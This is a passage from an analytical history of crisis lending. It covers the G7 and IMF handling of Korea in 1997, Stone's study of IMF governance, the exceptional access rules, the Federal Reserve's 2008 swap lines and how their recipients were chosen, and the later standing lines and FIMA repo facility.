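Finance ministries telephoned bankers over the Christmas holiday to press them to renew their loans. Central banks coordinated the effort, and the IMF helped the Bank of Korea track daily which banks were renewing, so that officials could again press any of their own country's banks that were not. The share of loans that banks renewed rose from a low of 10 per cent just before Christmas to nearly 80 per cent by late January. Korea then turned more than $20 billion of the debt into longer loans with a government guarantee.

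The G7 governments made this decision outside the Executive Board, which met on 30 December and brought forward $2 billion of the IMF's loan. The governments had power over the private banks, but they still relied on the IMF for information and money. The evaluation office argues that no single government or private institution could have coordinated the banks as well as the IMF, and the banks would have had less reason to stay without an IMF programme.

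Korea's economy shrank by 6.7 per cent in 1998 but grew by 10.7 per cent in 1999, and Korea repaid the IMF by 2001. The recovery suggests that Korea's main problem had been a shortage of dollars, which an earlier rollover might have relieved with less harm to the economy. The evaluation office accepts that the December rollover worked better than the first programme, but adds that governments were willing to try it only after the first programme had failed.

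### Stone's study of six crises

Stone could study such decisions unusually closely because the IMF's evaluation office gave him confidential files and he interviewed officials. His study covers Mexico in 1995, Indonesia and Korea in 1997, Russia and Brazil in 1998, and Argentina in 2001. The IMF published only a summary, Stone (2008), in *IMF Governance and Financial Crises with Systemic Importance*, because the full paper draws on highly classified documents.

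In all six cases, decisions moved from the Board to the G7 deputies. Stone found that the IMF set aside its normal lending limits and settled the size of each loan by informal bargaining, usually in a conference call among the deputies, with the United States central every time. In some cases he could not reconstruct how they reached the figure. By the time a loan came to the Board, management had secured a comfortable majority.

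Governments often left loan conditions to the IMF. Stone found that they intervened most heavily in Asia, where the United States dominated the choice of structural reforms in Indonesia and Korea. This is a stronger claim than the IMF's evaluation office made in 2003, although both had seen the internal files. He also found that large shareholders often pressed IMF management to excuse borrowers that had missed their targets. This happened repeatedly in Russia and Argentina, and in his view it contributed to their crises.

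Stone's statistical work supports the finding on enforcement. Among 26 post-Communist countries, those that received a lot of American aid had their IMF loans suspended for much shorter periods after missing targets. They also broke their promises more often and had higher inflation. He found a similar pattern in 53 African countries, where former French colonies and Commonwealth members also received more lenient treatment. Few of those African loans can have involved emergencies for Washington, Paris or London. This fits poorly with Stone's wider claim that powerful states save their influence for moments when they care intensely, unless the amount of aid reflects how much they cared.

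Stone also reports that in most cases American preferences differed little from those of other G7 governments or from the IMF's preferred strategy. This weakens any account in which one state forces its will on the rest, because when the United States, Germany and the IMF's staff all want the same loan, no one can tell from the outcome which of them was in charge. But the G7 countries were mostly creditors, and their agreement left out more than 170 other members, including every likely borrower. What looks like American control of the IMF may therefore often have been control by a small group in which the United States was the strongest member.

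Stone accepts that a crisis requires speed, secrecy and a leading role for the governments with the money, but he objects that nobody can establish afterwards who decided what. As a result, staff have little reason to give the Board candid warnings, and management has little protection when a powerful government asks for a favour. He recommends that the IMF release its internal papers once they no longer affect current operations. This would not slow down any rescue.

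A larger difficulty is that the papers may not show how a decision was made. The evaluation office found little written evidence of how the Korean rollover came about and relied mostly on interviews. Officials who expect publication could write down even less. A duty to record who took part in a decision and what they asked for would therefore have to come before a duty to publish.

### The exceptional access rules of 2002

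The IMF did try to bring its very large loans under rules. In September 2002, after its lending to Argentina had ended in default, the Board agreed on four tests that a country in a capital-market crisis must meet to borrow above the normal limits:

- Its need for foreign currency is exceptional and too large for a normal loan.
- Its debt is sustainable with high probability, meaning that it can very likely repay without a restructuring.
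- It has good prospects of borrowing from private markets again before the IMF's loans fall due.
- Its policies, and its government's ability to carry them out, offer a reasonably strong chance of success.

Early in 2003 the Board added procedures that required management to consult directors before it finished negotiating, staff to justify the loan in more detail, and the IMF to evaluate each programme within a year of its end. The second test mattered most because it was supposed to stop the IMF from lending to a country whose debts were too large to repay. Such a loan lets private creditors get their money out and postpones the losses.

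In May 2010, Greece asked the IMF for €30 billion, more than 32 times its quota and a larger loan than Korea's both in amount and relative to quota. IMF staff could not say that Greek debt was sustainable with high probability, as the rule required. The Board approved the loan without requiring a restructuring, and in the same decision changed the rule so that a country with doubtful debts could still borrow if its default might spread internationally. European governments, whose banks held much of the debt, wanted the loan to go ahead. Germany had abstained on the loan to Mexico partly because it disliked rescuing private investors, but German banks were among Greece's creditors. Greece restructured its debt in 2012, after repaying many private creditors.

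A Greek default in 2010 could well have caused runs on other European countries. But most of the crises in which powerful members want to break the rule are ones that might spread, so an exception for such crises left little restraint on them. The IMF abolished the exception in January 2016 and replaced it with a more flexible test for countries whose debt was neither clearly sustainable nor clearly unsustainable. Argentina fell into that middle category in 2018 and received the largest loan in the IMF's history, about $57 billion.

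The duty to evaluate programmes afterwards lasted better. In its 2013 review of the Greek programme, the IMF admitted notable failures and said that an earlier debt restructuring would have been desirable. In its 2021 review of the Argentine loan, it concluded that the programme had not met its objectives. The reviews could not undo the lending, but they gave members a public account of it, which members had never received for Korea's second line of defence while it still mattered.

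## 2007–2009: The Federal Reserve's dollar swap lines

The largest American rescue outside the IMF went mostly to rich countries. Between December 2007 and October 2008, the Federal Reserve opened swap lines with fourteen central banks. Their debt to the Fed peaked at $586 billion in December 2008, more than twice what the IMF could have lent to all its members together. Ten served advanced economies. The other four served Brazil, Mexico, Korea and Singapore, all but Singapore having borrowed from the IMF since 1995.

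### Why European banks ran short of dollars

Before the crisis, European banks bought large amounts of American mortgage securities and other dollar assets. They had few American depositors, so they relied on short-term dollar loans, often from American money market funds. *The Politics of Rescuing the World's Financial System* (Broz, 2014) reports that the dollar assets of banks outside the United States peaked at $10 trillion, about equal to the total assets of American commercial banks.

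Suppose a German bank owns $1 billion of mortgage securities that mature in twenty years, and pays for them with three-month loans. If its lenders refuse to renew, it has to find $1 billion within three months. It can sell the securities, but other banks are selling too, so it takes a loss and pushes prices down further. It can borrow euros and exchange them for dollars, but so many banks are trying to do this that it is very expensive. Its central bank can create unlimited euros but no dollars. The euro area's central banks held foreign currency worth about $200 billion, and they eventually borrowed more than $310 billion from the Federal Reserve.

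The shortage also interfered with American monetary policy. The Federal Reserve sets a target for the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend each other dollars overnight. European banks rushed to borrow in that market as soon as it opened, so the rate jumped in the morning and fell in the afternoon, after the European working day ended. *The Federal Reserve's Swap Lines* (Sheets, Truman and Lowery, 2018) gives this as a main reason for the first swap lines. Sheets ran the Federal Reserve's international staff at the time and Lowery was a senior Treasury official, so they know the subject first-hand but are also defending their own work.

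### From $24 billion to no limit

On 6 December 2007 the FOMC approved a $20 billion swap line for the European Central Bank (ECB), and a few days later a $4 billion line for the Swiss National Bank. William Poole, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, voted against both because the two central banks had large reserves of their own. The ECB did not want to look like a borrower. It presented itself as helping the Federal Reserve with an American problem, and passed on to the Federal Reserve all the interest it earned from lending the dollars.

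These lines were far too small for what followed. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and lenders stopped trusting almost every bank. By the end of October the Federal Reserve had added twelve central banks:

| Central bank | When the line opened | Limit at the end of October 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| ECB, Switzerland | December 2007 | None |
| Japan, United Kingdom | 18 September 2008 | None |
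| Canada | 18 September | $30 billion |
| Australia, Sweden | 24 September | $30 billion each |
| Denmark, Norway | 24 September | $15 billion each |
| New Zealand | 28 October | $15 billion |
| Brazil, Mexico, Korea, Singapore | 29 October | $30 billion each |

The most important change came on 13 October, when the Federal Reserve removed the caps on its swap lines with the ECB, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It removed Japan's cap a day later. These central banks could now lend their own banks as many dollars as the banks wanted at a fixed interest rate, provided the banks had collateral, so banks no longer had to worry that the dollars would run out.

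A law passed in October 2008 made it easier for the Federal Reserve to lend dollars through swap lines. Dollars lent this way end up in banks' accounts at the Federal Reserve. If banks hold far more than they need, they try to lend the surplus overnight, and the federal funds rate falls towards zero. Before the law, the Federal Reserve had to absorb the extra dollars, for example by selling Treasury securities, and its stock of these was limited. The law let it pay interest on the money in these accounts, which gave banks less reason to lend the surplus at low rates. The Federal Reserve could then create dollars to lend abroad without losing control of interest rates at home.

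The borrowing central banks usually paid 1 percentage point more than the average overnight rate that markets expected over the term of the loan. For a three-month loan in late October, that expected average was below 1 per cent. Banks in the United States, including branches of foreign banks, could borrow at about the expected rate in the Federal Reserve's own auctions, so dollars cost more in Europe. According to Sheets and colleagues, this difference was politically appealing. It also gave banks a reason to repay as soon as private lenders returned.

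### The afternoon of 28 October

The swap lines for emerging markets began when the borrowers asked for them. Guillermo Ortiz, who as finance minister had told Rubin in January 1995 that Mexico could not make its payments, was now governor of the Bank of Mexico. In October 2008 he asked the Federal Reserve for a swap line. Several large Mexican companies had bet against a rise in the dollar and were losing heavily, and Ortiz feared that investors would lose confidence in the whole economy. He promised to use Mexico's own reserves first.

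The FOMC discussed the proposal on 28 October. The Federal Reserve's transcript, *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on October 28-29, 2008* (2008), is the fullest record of how officials chose the recipients. Sheets recommended swap lines of $30 billion each for Brazil, Mexico, Korea and Singapore until the end of April 2009. He argued that all four mattered to the world economy, Singapore as a financial centre and the others because each produced around $1 trillion a year. He also argued that they had run sensible policies, that they were suffering from other countries' mistakes, and that a swap line would probably help them.

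He illustrated the last point with the refusal of Iceland's request for $1 billion to $2 billion. Iceland's banks owed about $170 billion, so the line would have covered roughly 1 per cent of what their creditors might demand. The four recommended countries, by contrast, had no immediate plans to draw on their lines. A lender of last resort has good reason to favour borrowers that are short of cash over those that may be bankrupt, but in practice this test favoured the countries that needed the money least.

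At the same meeting, the Fed approved a $15 billion swap line for New Zealand without discussion. Sheets thought India's economy fell just short of the size standard, yet New Zealand's was about a tenth as large. The Fed therefore applied the size test only to emerging markets.

The new lines also had safeguards that the richer countries' lines lacked. Each drawing was limited to $5 billion and needed approval from a subcommittee of the FOMC, and the borrower had to announce what it did with the dollars. If the borrower failed to repay, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York could seize other assets it held for that central bank. Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, pointed out that a country planning to default could withdraw those assets first. Sheets conceded this, but said the country would have to move quickly because no drawing lasted more than three months.

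James Bullard of the St. Louis Fed asked why Brazil could not use its line the way Switzerland was using its own. The Swiss central bank was drawing on its line to help buy up to $60 billion of assets from a single troubled bank. Sheets called the Swiss purchase a special case and said he was not prepared to give the new borrowers "carte blanche".

### Why not use their own reserves?

Gary Stern, president of the Minneapolis Fed, asked about countries with large reserves, "what are reserves for if they don't use them in these circumstances?" Donald Kohn, the Federal Reserve's vice chairman, answered that these countries were already using some. If they needed more dollars, they would have to sell American securities, including bonds from the agencies that finance American mortgages, which could raise US mortgage rates.

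Janet Yellen, then president of the San Francisco Fed, put the case more generally a year later. She argued that only swaps help everybody in a worldwide shortage, because they create new dollars, while a country like Korea that sells American bonds gets dollars another investor already had. Her argument is strong for the system as a whole but weaker for a few countries with modest needs, because investors at the time wanted more Treasury securities than they could find, as Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed, admitted at the October meeting.

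Jeffrey Lacker of the Richmond Fed suggested lending to the four countries against their Treasury securities instead of their own currencies, which would have given the Federal Reserve much better protection. Rosengren wanted to offer such loans to other countries as well. Any central bank with enough Treasury securities in New York could then borrow, and the Federal Reserve would not have to judge whether a country such as Chile was important enough to qualify.

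His plan would have replaced a judgement about countries with a rule about collateral. Kohn worried that asking for collateral would suggest doubts about the borrowers, and Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed thought it would insult them. Ben Bernanke, the chairman, said that the Federal Reserve would have to renegotiate everything, and he wanted to announce the lines with the IMF the next day. These objections show how hard it was to introduce a rule after the officials had already made their choice, but not that the rule would have worked badly.

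### Who chose the four?

Bernanke told the committee that he had spoken to Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. Both agreed that these were the right four countries, on diplomatic as well as economic grounds, and that the Federal Reserve should probably stop there. Their departments warned of a "pile on" if it went further, with more governments asking for swap lines and more political pressure to agree.

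Charles Plosser, president of the Philadelphia Fed, disliked having to consult the State Department about swap partners. "I'm not sure those are the criteria we want to be using," he said. He also feared that refused countries would band together to demand the same treatment, and that investors would start to doubt any country left off the list. Fisher, a former trade negotiator, was more comfortable with diplomatic considerations. He called Brazil "the dodgiest of the lot" but wanted to include it because he saw it as a critical part of the hemisphere, and he suggested that the committee might one day consider Chile.

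All ten voting members supported the four lines, though Plosser and Stern did so reluctantly. They agreed that the bar for any other country should be high and that the full committee would have to approve any further line. The Fed never added another emerging market.

By the time the FOMC voted, though, the important choices had been made. Staff had discouraged other applicants and consulted two government departments, and Rosengren remarked that "these four are a done deal". Stone describes a similar sequence at the IMF, where the real bargaining happens before the directors see a proposal. The FOMC was debating the use of American money and could legally refuse, but it too was working from a timetable and a list that others had prepared.

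### The IMF's loan that nobody wanted

Sheets gave the committee two reasons for not sending the four countries to the IMF. The IMF could lend only about $250 billion in all, and the four lines came to $120 billion, almost half of that. The countries were also very reluctant to go to the IMF. Korea's finance minister, Kang Man-soo, cited Koreans' hostility to it, which dated from 1997, and Fisher thought that Singapore's founding leader, Lee Kuan Yew, would consider going there beneath his dignity.

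The IMF still had a part in the plan. It was about to create a quick loan of its own, and Sheets expected to send it the countries that the Federal Reserve turned down. Bernanke had spoken that morning to the IMF's managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, who agreed that the two schemes complemented each other. The Federal Reserve and the IMF would announce the schemes on the same day, to create what Bernanke called "an impression of cooperation and coordination".

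The IMF's Executive Board approved the Short-Term Liquidity Facility on the morning of 29 October. As the IMF (2008) explained at a press conference that day, it was for countries whose policies were already sound and which needed only cash. A country with a good record could borrow without promising any new policies. According to Chey (2012), in *Why Did the US Federal Reserve Unprecedentedly Offer Swap Lines*, even the full amount would have been less than the Federal Reserve was offering:

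| | Federal Reserve line | IMF facility |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | $30 billion | $23 billion |
| Korea | $30 billion | $22 billion |
| Mexico | $30 billion | $24 billion |
| Singapore | $30 billion | $7 billion |
| Length of each loan | Up to three months | Three months, at most three times in a year |
| Who approves it | FOMC subcommittee | IMF Executive Board |

No country applied, and the IMF closed the facility in March 2009, according to a note on the IMF's *A New Facility for Market Access Countries* (2008). Sheets and colleagues blame its light conditions and the stigma of borrowing from the IMF. Investors can take an application as a sign that a government may be in trouble, so a loan meant to reassure them can frighten them. The IMF had the same problem with an earlier credit line for strong countries, which nobody used. When reporters raised this at the press conference, John Lipsky,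 the IMF's second-in-command, answered that the earlier scheme had been cumbersome.

The Federal Reserve's offer probably further discouraged countries from using the IMF's facility. Only countries with strong policies could use the facility, and the Federal Reserve made four of the most obvious candidates a better offer the same day. If Korea and Mexico had used the facility first, other governments might have found it easier to follow. Many of the countries in the worst trouble did not qualify. Hungary and Ukraine, for example, took ordinary IMF loans with conditions.

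The Federal Reserve's plans may also have prompted the IMF to create the facility. The IMF moved unusually fast once it knew about the swap lines, and Sheets told the FOMC that a week earlier he would have thought such speed impossible. He and his co-authors suspect that the IMF would otherwise have kept deliberating, though they admit that this is speculation. If they are right, the prospect of American lending got the IMF to act, which is consistent with Stone's argument about outside options, but no country borrowed from the facility.

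The IMF could have had a larger role. Truman proposed at the time that the Federal Reserve lend dollars to the IMF, which would lend them on to emerging markets, but this would have needed a vote in Congress. The Federal Reserve could also have asked the four countries to accept closer IMF supervision while they had a line, or to seek an IMF programme if they could not repay on time. Its officials thought these conditions unnecessary for countries with good policies, and the conditions would have made the lines less attractive to those countries.

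### The countries that were refused

The Federal Reserve removed most of the applicants' names from the transcript before publishing it. "We have done everything we possibly can to discourage it," Sheets said of further requests. *Drawing the line* (Sahasrabuddhe, 2019) lists seven refusals that other sources confirm, though there may have been more: Chile, the Dominican Republic, Iceland, India, Indonesia, Peru and Turkey.

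Iceland turned to the IMF and raised its interest rate from 12 to 18 per cent before the IMF's Board voted on its loan. The Dominican Republic took an IMF loan a year later. Turkey negotiated with the IMF for more than a year, then decided not to borrow. Indonesia arranged $5.5 billion of standby loans from Japan, Australia, the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, and a yuan swap line from China. India, Chile and Peru relied mainly on their own reserves. According to *IMF and Fed plan bailouts for emerging markets*, Chile could have borrowed up to $6.4 billion from the IMF's new facility, about a fifth of what each of the four emerging economies chosen for Fed swap lines could draw.

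Sheets said explicitly that European emerging markets were supposed to ask the ECB, and the ECB was selective too. It gave Denmark a swap line but would lend to Hungary only against securities in euros, the kind of secured loan that Fisher had thought would insult Mexico.

### Four explanations for the choice

The Federal Reserve's stated criteria don't explain why Brazil got a swap line and India did not. Both economies produced more than $1 trillion a year, and American banks had slightly more at stake in India. Researchers have looked for a better explanation by comparing many countries statistically and by reconstructing the Fed's decision.

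*Selective Swap Arrangements and the Global Financial Crisis* (Aizenman and Pasricha, 2009) compared 27 emerging markets, four of which received swap lines. The best predictor of receiving one was the share of American banks' foreign lending that went to the country, which averaged 3 per cent for the recipients and 0.6 per cent for the others. Used alone, this share correctly classified two of the four recipients and 22 of the 23 others. Trade with the United States, openness to foreign capital and past defaults were much weaker predictors on their own.

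Broz included advanced economies and got a similar result. He estimated that a country had a 13 per cent chance of receiving a swap line if American banks had $1 billion at stake there, and a 57 per cent chance if they had $41 billion. Countries with low inflation were also more likely to receive one. Trade with the United States made no clear difference, although the Federal Reserve had listed it among its criteria. Broz concludes that the lines served American financial interests.

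Sahasrabuddhe studied up to 154 economies and found that those more open to foreign capital were more likely to get a swap line. With other factors held at their averages, the chance rose from about 3 per cent for a mostly closed economy to about 20 per cent for a fully open one. But Sahasrabuddhe thinks openness was not enough for emerging markets. The four chosen countries also had growing influence in international economic bodies and did not challenge American leadership there. Chile was open but had little influence, while India restricted capital flows and wanted to reform the system. The governor of India's central bank later said that American officials had objected to the rupee's limited convertibility.

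This explanation fits Brazil and India better than bank lending does. The statistical support is less direct, because Sahasrabuddhe combined bank lending, trade, size and financial weight in a single measure, which can't show whether openness mattered more than bank lending. Rich countries also tend to be more open, and ten of the fourteen recipients were advanced economies.

Chey, who worked at the Bank of Korea during the crisis, relies on timing. According to him, the Federal Reserve turned Korea down until the middle of October, partly because the won was not an international currency. Then the diplomacy changed:

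| Date in October 2008 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 | American and European leaders announce a summit on the crisis |
| 21 | President Bush telephones the Korean president to ask for cooperation |
| 22 | Bush announces that he will host the summit, for the G20 group of large economies |
| 24 | The Federal Reserve asks Korea for a formal request |
| 29 | The Federal Reserve announces the four lines |

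Chey thinks the United States wanted allies in its argument with Europe about how to reform the financial system. Brazil chaired the G20 in 2008, and Korea was due to chair it in 2010. A Korean official said the Federal Reserve's swap line could be understood as a request for support.

But the financial crisis was also getting worse during those weeks. Between 12 September and 22 October, the price of a dollar rose from 1,109 to 1,467 won. Bernanke told the FOMC that the talks had begun some time before as a precaution and had since become urgent. Nobody mentioned the G20 in the committee's discussion of the lines. G20 membership is also a poor guide to who received one, because India, Indonesia and Turkey were members and got nothing, while Singapore was not a member and got $30 billion. Chey replies that Singapore sat on another important body, the Financial Stability Forum, and that the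 United States also considered how much damage each country could do to the US economy, but with enough added factors like these the theory can fit almost any list of recipients.

### What four cases can prove

The Federal Reserve almost certainly favoured countries with close financial ties to the United States, or with something that usually accompanies such ties. In Aizenman and Pasricha's data on 27 emerging markets, the four that received swap lines were all among the five where American banks had lent most, and India was the other. Even with only four recipients, chance is an unlikely explanation. Only 5 of the 17,550 possible groups of four fall entirely within the top five, so a random choice would produce this result about once in 3,500 tries.

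The sample cannot show which of these factors mattered, because they tend to occur together. Countries where American banks lend a lot also tend to be large, to trade with the United States and to hold many dollars. Aizenman and Pasricha predicted every case correctly when they used all four of their variables, but four variables can easily fit a sample with only four recipients. India and Brazil are the most useful comparison, but they differ in openness, location, diplomacy and whether they chaired the G20, so comparing them cannot isolate any one factor.

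Even a perfect correlation with bank lending would not reveal the officials' motive. They would have chosen countries where large banks had lent heavily whether they wanted to protect those banks' profits or prevent a collapse of the American financial system. Chey also points out that in 2001, when Brazil needed the IMF, it had 4.1 per cent of American banks' foreign lending, a larger share than in 2008, but got no Federal Reserve line. The most likely reason is that American banks were not close to failure in 2001, and the same exposure is far more dangerous when lenders are already in trouble.

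As Broz notes, without a list of the countries that requested swap lines, we cannot tell whether a country lacked one because the Federal Reserve refused or because the country never applied. Such a list, with the reasons for each decision, would help more than another regression.

### What the lines achieved

Most researchers think the lines eased the dollar shortage. Sheets and colleagues cite work by Allen and Moessner, who found that the extra cost of borrowing dollars fell substantially only after the Federal Reserve removed the caps on 13 October. The effect is hard to isolate because the US government announced on 14 October that it would put capital into American banks and guarantee much of their new debt, which also reassured lenders. Two weeks later William Dudley, who ran the Federal Reserve's market operations, still described the improvement as "grudging".

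The swap lines for four emerging markets clearly lifted the recipients' currencies, at least for a day. According to Aizenman and Pasricha, these currencies rose by about 4 per cent on average the day after the announcement, while those of other emerging markets fell slightly. All four later dropped below their earlier level. The cost of insuring the recipients' government debt fell by 19.5 per cent, compared with 15.8 per cent elsewhere, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The lines may have done little for the four recipients in particular, or they may have reassured investors about emerging markets in general.

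Korea offers the best evidence that the loans themselves mattered. Its drawings peaked at a little over $16 billion in early 2009. Baba and Shim found that the strain in the market eased when the Bank of Korea lent out dollars from its swap line, but not when it lent out dollars from its own reserves. A plausible reason is that investors were watching the reserves, and every dollar the bank lent from them left less to cover Korea's debts. Mexico drew $3.2 billion once, as a precaution, and Brazil and Singapore drew nothing.

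Drawings fell sharply in the first half of 2009, as private lending resumed and the higher price of the swaps discouraged banks. All the borrowers repaid with interest, and the Federal Reserve closed the lines on 1 February 2010, though it reopened some of them that May, when the euro area's debt crisis began. As with Mexico in 1995, full repayment does not prove that the risk was small. But these loans were much safer than Rubin's five-year swaps, because they went mainly to the central banks of rich countries and lasted three months at most.

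### Congress finds out

Congress had no vote on the swap lines and paid them little attention until the sums grew. In July 2009 Representative Alan Grayson asked Bernanke which banks had received the half a trillion dollars. Bernanke said he did not know, because the foreign central banks had chosen them. Swaps are designed this way, which protects the Federal Reserve from losses on the loans but made Bernanke's answer politically awkward.

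The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered a one-time audit of the Federal Reserve's crisis lending, which made public the Fed's official criteria for the swap lines. Representative Ron Paul proposed opening the Fed's dealings with foreign central banks and its interest rate decisions to regular audits, saying the foreign lending had brought American taxpayers no benefit. The House passed his bill by 327 votes to 98 in July 2012, with all but one of the Republicans and almost half of the Democrats in favour. Democratic leaders in the Senate blocked it.

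Broz found that Democrats who received a larger share of their campaign money from big international banks were much less likely to vote for the bill. He estimated that a Democrat who got nothing from these banks had a 58 per cent chance of voting yes, compared with 20 per cent for one who got 1 per cent of their campaign money from them. The banks may have bought protection for the Federal Reserve, or they may have given money to politicians who already agreed with them.

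Congress limited the ESF for two years after 1995, but it put no limits on the swap lines after 2008, although they were almost thirty times as large as the American package for Mexico. The Federal Reserve had already ended the programme and made a profit. It had also never asked Congress for the money, whereas Clinton had asked and had in effect been turned down.

### Did the Federal Reserve bypass anyone?

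The Federal Reserve's defenders say that it was doing its domestic job, because Congress requires it to pursue stable prices and high employment in the United States, and a collapse of foreign banks would have damaged both. Sheets and colleagues call this enlightened self-interest. Hardie and Maxfield, whose work Sahasrabuddhe disputes, go further and see no sign that the United States used the lines to reward its friends. In their view, the United States was defending itself, and a central bank that does so with its own currency does not undermine the IMF.

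For the ten advanced economies, the claim that the swap lines did not bypass the IMF is largely right. The IMF lends to governments, and the borrowers here were commercial banks short of dollars, which only the Federal Reserve could create. The IMF also had less than half the money required. Central banks had been arranging swap lines with one another since 1962, so the Federal Reserve had no multilateral procedure to avoid.

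This argument is less convincing for Brazil, Mexico, Korea and Singapore. Helping countries like these through a dollar shortage was the IMF's job, and American officials knew it. Sheets and colleagues recall asking whether the Federal Reserve was intruding on the IMF's role. The Federal Reserve's domestic mandate explains why it wanted to act, but American rescues, including the 1995 rescue of Mexico, have usually had a domestic reason. Whether a rescue bypasses the IMF depends on who makes the decisions, and the IMF's Executive Board had no say over which countries got a swap line, how large it was or when it would end.

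The swap lines were a mild bypass of the IMF, because its managing director approved of them, the borrowers preferred them, and they left the IMF with more money for other countries. That money mattered because, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, the IMF's own extra borrowing arrived only "just in time" for it to meet requests. The episode also provides the kind of evidence needed to support McDowell's theory, because officials said before they lent that the IMF was too small. They had also expected it to be too slow, but by the time of the vote it had a facility ready for the next morning. The remaining reasons for bypassing the IMF were its lack of money and the borrowers' dislike of it.

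The arrangement mainly disadvantaged the countries left off the list, including India and Indonesia. To choose among emerging markets, the Federal Reserve had to judge whose policies were sound and whose troubles could spread, as the IMF's staff and Board ordinarily do. Kohn later said that it had been "uncomfortable" for the FOMC to act as "arbiter of the soundness of other countries' policies". A government that disagrees with such a judgement at the IMF has a director who can argue its case, but India and Indonesia had no one to do so at the FOMC.

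## 2010–2024: Standing lines for five and what others built

When the euro area's debt crisis began in May 2010, the FOMC reopened swap lines with only five of its fourteen partners: the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Canada, Japan and Switzerland. By the end of 2013, these five lines were permanent. Other countries relied on substitutes, some of which predated the 2008 swap lines.

### From an emergency measure to a standing one

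The new lines were due to end in January 2011, and the FOMC extended them four times. In November 2011 it also cut the premium borrowers paid over the expected market rate from 1 percentage point to half a point. According to the financial journalist Beckner, committee members thought a lower price would reduce the stigma of borrowing from a central bank. Lacker cast the only vote against.

In October 2013 the FOMC voted unanimously to remove the swap lines' expiry date. According to the minutes, a couple of participants had reservations, either about swap lines with foreign central banks in general or about how the committee would govern standing ones.

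The worry about governance was reasonable. Until then, the lines expired unless the FOMC renewed them, so somebody had to make the case for them every year or so. Now they continue until the committee votes to end them, and it reviews the list of partners once a year. The chairman approves drawings after consulting a small subcommittee, which consults the full committee before the first drawing only if there is time. The chairman can delegate approval of later, routine drawings to the manager of the Fed's market operations.

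The Federal Reserve (2013) called the lines "a prudent liquidity backstop". A backstop works partly without being used, because lenders have less reason to stop lending to a French bank if they know the ECB can get dollars for it. An expiry date would weaken that assurance just when investors were nervous.

In *Intermediated Dollar Lending of Last Resort*, Ding, Lewis and Zeng (2024) argue that the same assurance leads banks to borrow and invest more in dollars in calm years, while their central banks hold fewer dollar reserves. The next crisis then requires more help from the Fed, which the paper calls a "policy ratchet effect". Its model predicts that private foreign investors will hold more US Treasury securities and foreign governments fewer. Holdings did shift this way in the 2010s, but the paper does not claim that the swap lines caused the shift.

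### Korea's proposal to the G20

Korea tried to get a similar guarantee for more countries. It was due to host the G20 summit in November 2010, nine months after its own line with the Fed had closed. Rhee Chang-yong, an official preparing the summit, told China Daily (2010) that Korea had about $240 billion of reserves in 2008 and was confident it could last a year, but investors were not convinced. In his view, the swap lines from the Fed and China's central bank were what really helped.

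The Korean government proposed a global system of swaps modelled on those of 2008. According to the Korea Economic Institute's *The Seoul G-20 Five Years On*, the government wanted to make swap lines more permanent and reduce the IMF's role in crises. It argued that countries would then need to save fewer dollars. A speech in the US-Korea Institute's *Mitigating Risks Opening Ceremony* (2010) set out four principles for a global safety net: certainty, sufficiency, freedom from stigma and as little moral hazard as possible.

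The first and last of these are hard to combine. China and Germany opposed the plan because of moral hazard, although most emerging markets welcomed it. Neither country needed the scheme, since China had the world's largest reserves and German banks could already get dollars through the ECB. Ding and colleagues' work suggests that the objection was nevertheless sound, but the same objection applies equally to the standing lines that protect German banks.

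A wider system would also have required the Fed to give up its choice of borrowers, which its officials had guarded closely in 2008.

The G20 instead welcomed changes at the IMF, which in August 2010 improved its credit line for countries with strong policies and added another for countries that fell slightly short of that standard. In 2017 IMF staff proposed a loan designed to work like a swap line. The Executive Board did not support it until April 2020, and the first borrower, Chile, signed up two years later.

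### Nine temporary lines and a loan against Treasuries

When the pandemic reached financial markets in March 2020, the Fed cut the premium on the standing lines to a quarter of a point. Four days later it opened temporary lines with the nine central banks that had joined the five in 2008, at twice their earlier limits. Lending through the fourteen lines reached $449 billion in May, according to Ding and colleagues.

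After twelve years, no country had joined the list or left it. Officials had days to act and could reuse agreements that lawyers had already negotiated, so keeping the same list does not prove that they still believed in the choices of 2008. But a list that the Fed drew up in a hurry, partly on diplomatic advice, had become the default for the next emergency.

On 31 March the Fed announced a facility for many of the remaining central banks. Under the FIMA (foreign and international monetary authorities) repo facility, a foreign central bank sells US Treasury securities to the Fed for dollars and agrees to buy them back, usually the next day, for slightly more. The two can renew the deal daily. Rosengren and Lacker had proposed much the same in 2008. The Fed now had a stronger motive of its own, because foreign investors were selling Treasury securities fast enough to disrupt the American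 market.

Because the securities protect the Fed, it can accept many more borrowers this way, though it still approves each one. Indonesia, which the Fed had refused in 2008, announced in April 2020 that it could borrow up to $60 billion through the facility. The facility became permanent in July 2021 with a cap of $60 billion per borrower, which led to a dispute in 2026.

| | Who can use it | Limit | What the borrower puts up | Duration |
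|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing swap lines | ECB, Britain, Canada, Japan, Switzerland | None | Its own currency | No end date |
| Temporary swap lines | Australia, Brazil, Korea, Mexico, Singapore, Sweden | $60 billion each | Its own currency | March 2020 to December 2021 |
| Temporary swap lines | Denmark, New Zealand, Norway | $30 billion each | Its own currency | March 2020 to December 2021 |
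| FIMA repo facility | Foreign authorities that the Fed approves | $60 billion each | US Treasury securities | Permanent since July 2021 |

(Mexico also has a much older $3 billion line with the Fed.)

The FIMA facility turns a country's savings into cash but does not add to them. A central bank with $15 billion of Treasury securities can borrow about $15 billion. With a $60 billion swap line, it could borrow $60 billion and keep the securities. Countries that have already spent their reserves, which are the most likely to need the IMF, cannot borrow from the facility.

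The two tools also give countries opposite incentives to hold dollars. Bahaj, Fuchs and Reis (2026) point out in *The global network of liquidity lines* that a swap line lets a country hold fewer dollars, while a repo facility makes the dollars it holds more useful. The richest countries can therefore save less for emergencies, while everyone else has a reason to save more.

### Larger reserves

The world's foreign currency reserves grew from about $2 trillion in 2000 to $7 trillion at the end of 2008 and $12 trillion in 2014. Half of the increase came before the Fed had refused any country a swap line, so exclusion from the lines cannot explain that half. Asian governments had learned the danger of running out of dollars in 1997. China, which held almost a third of the 2014 total, had been buying dollars for years to hold down the yuan and help its exporters.

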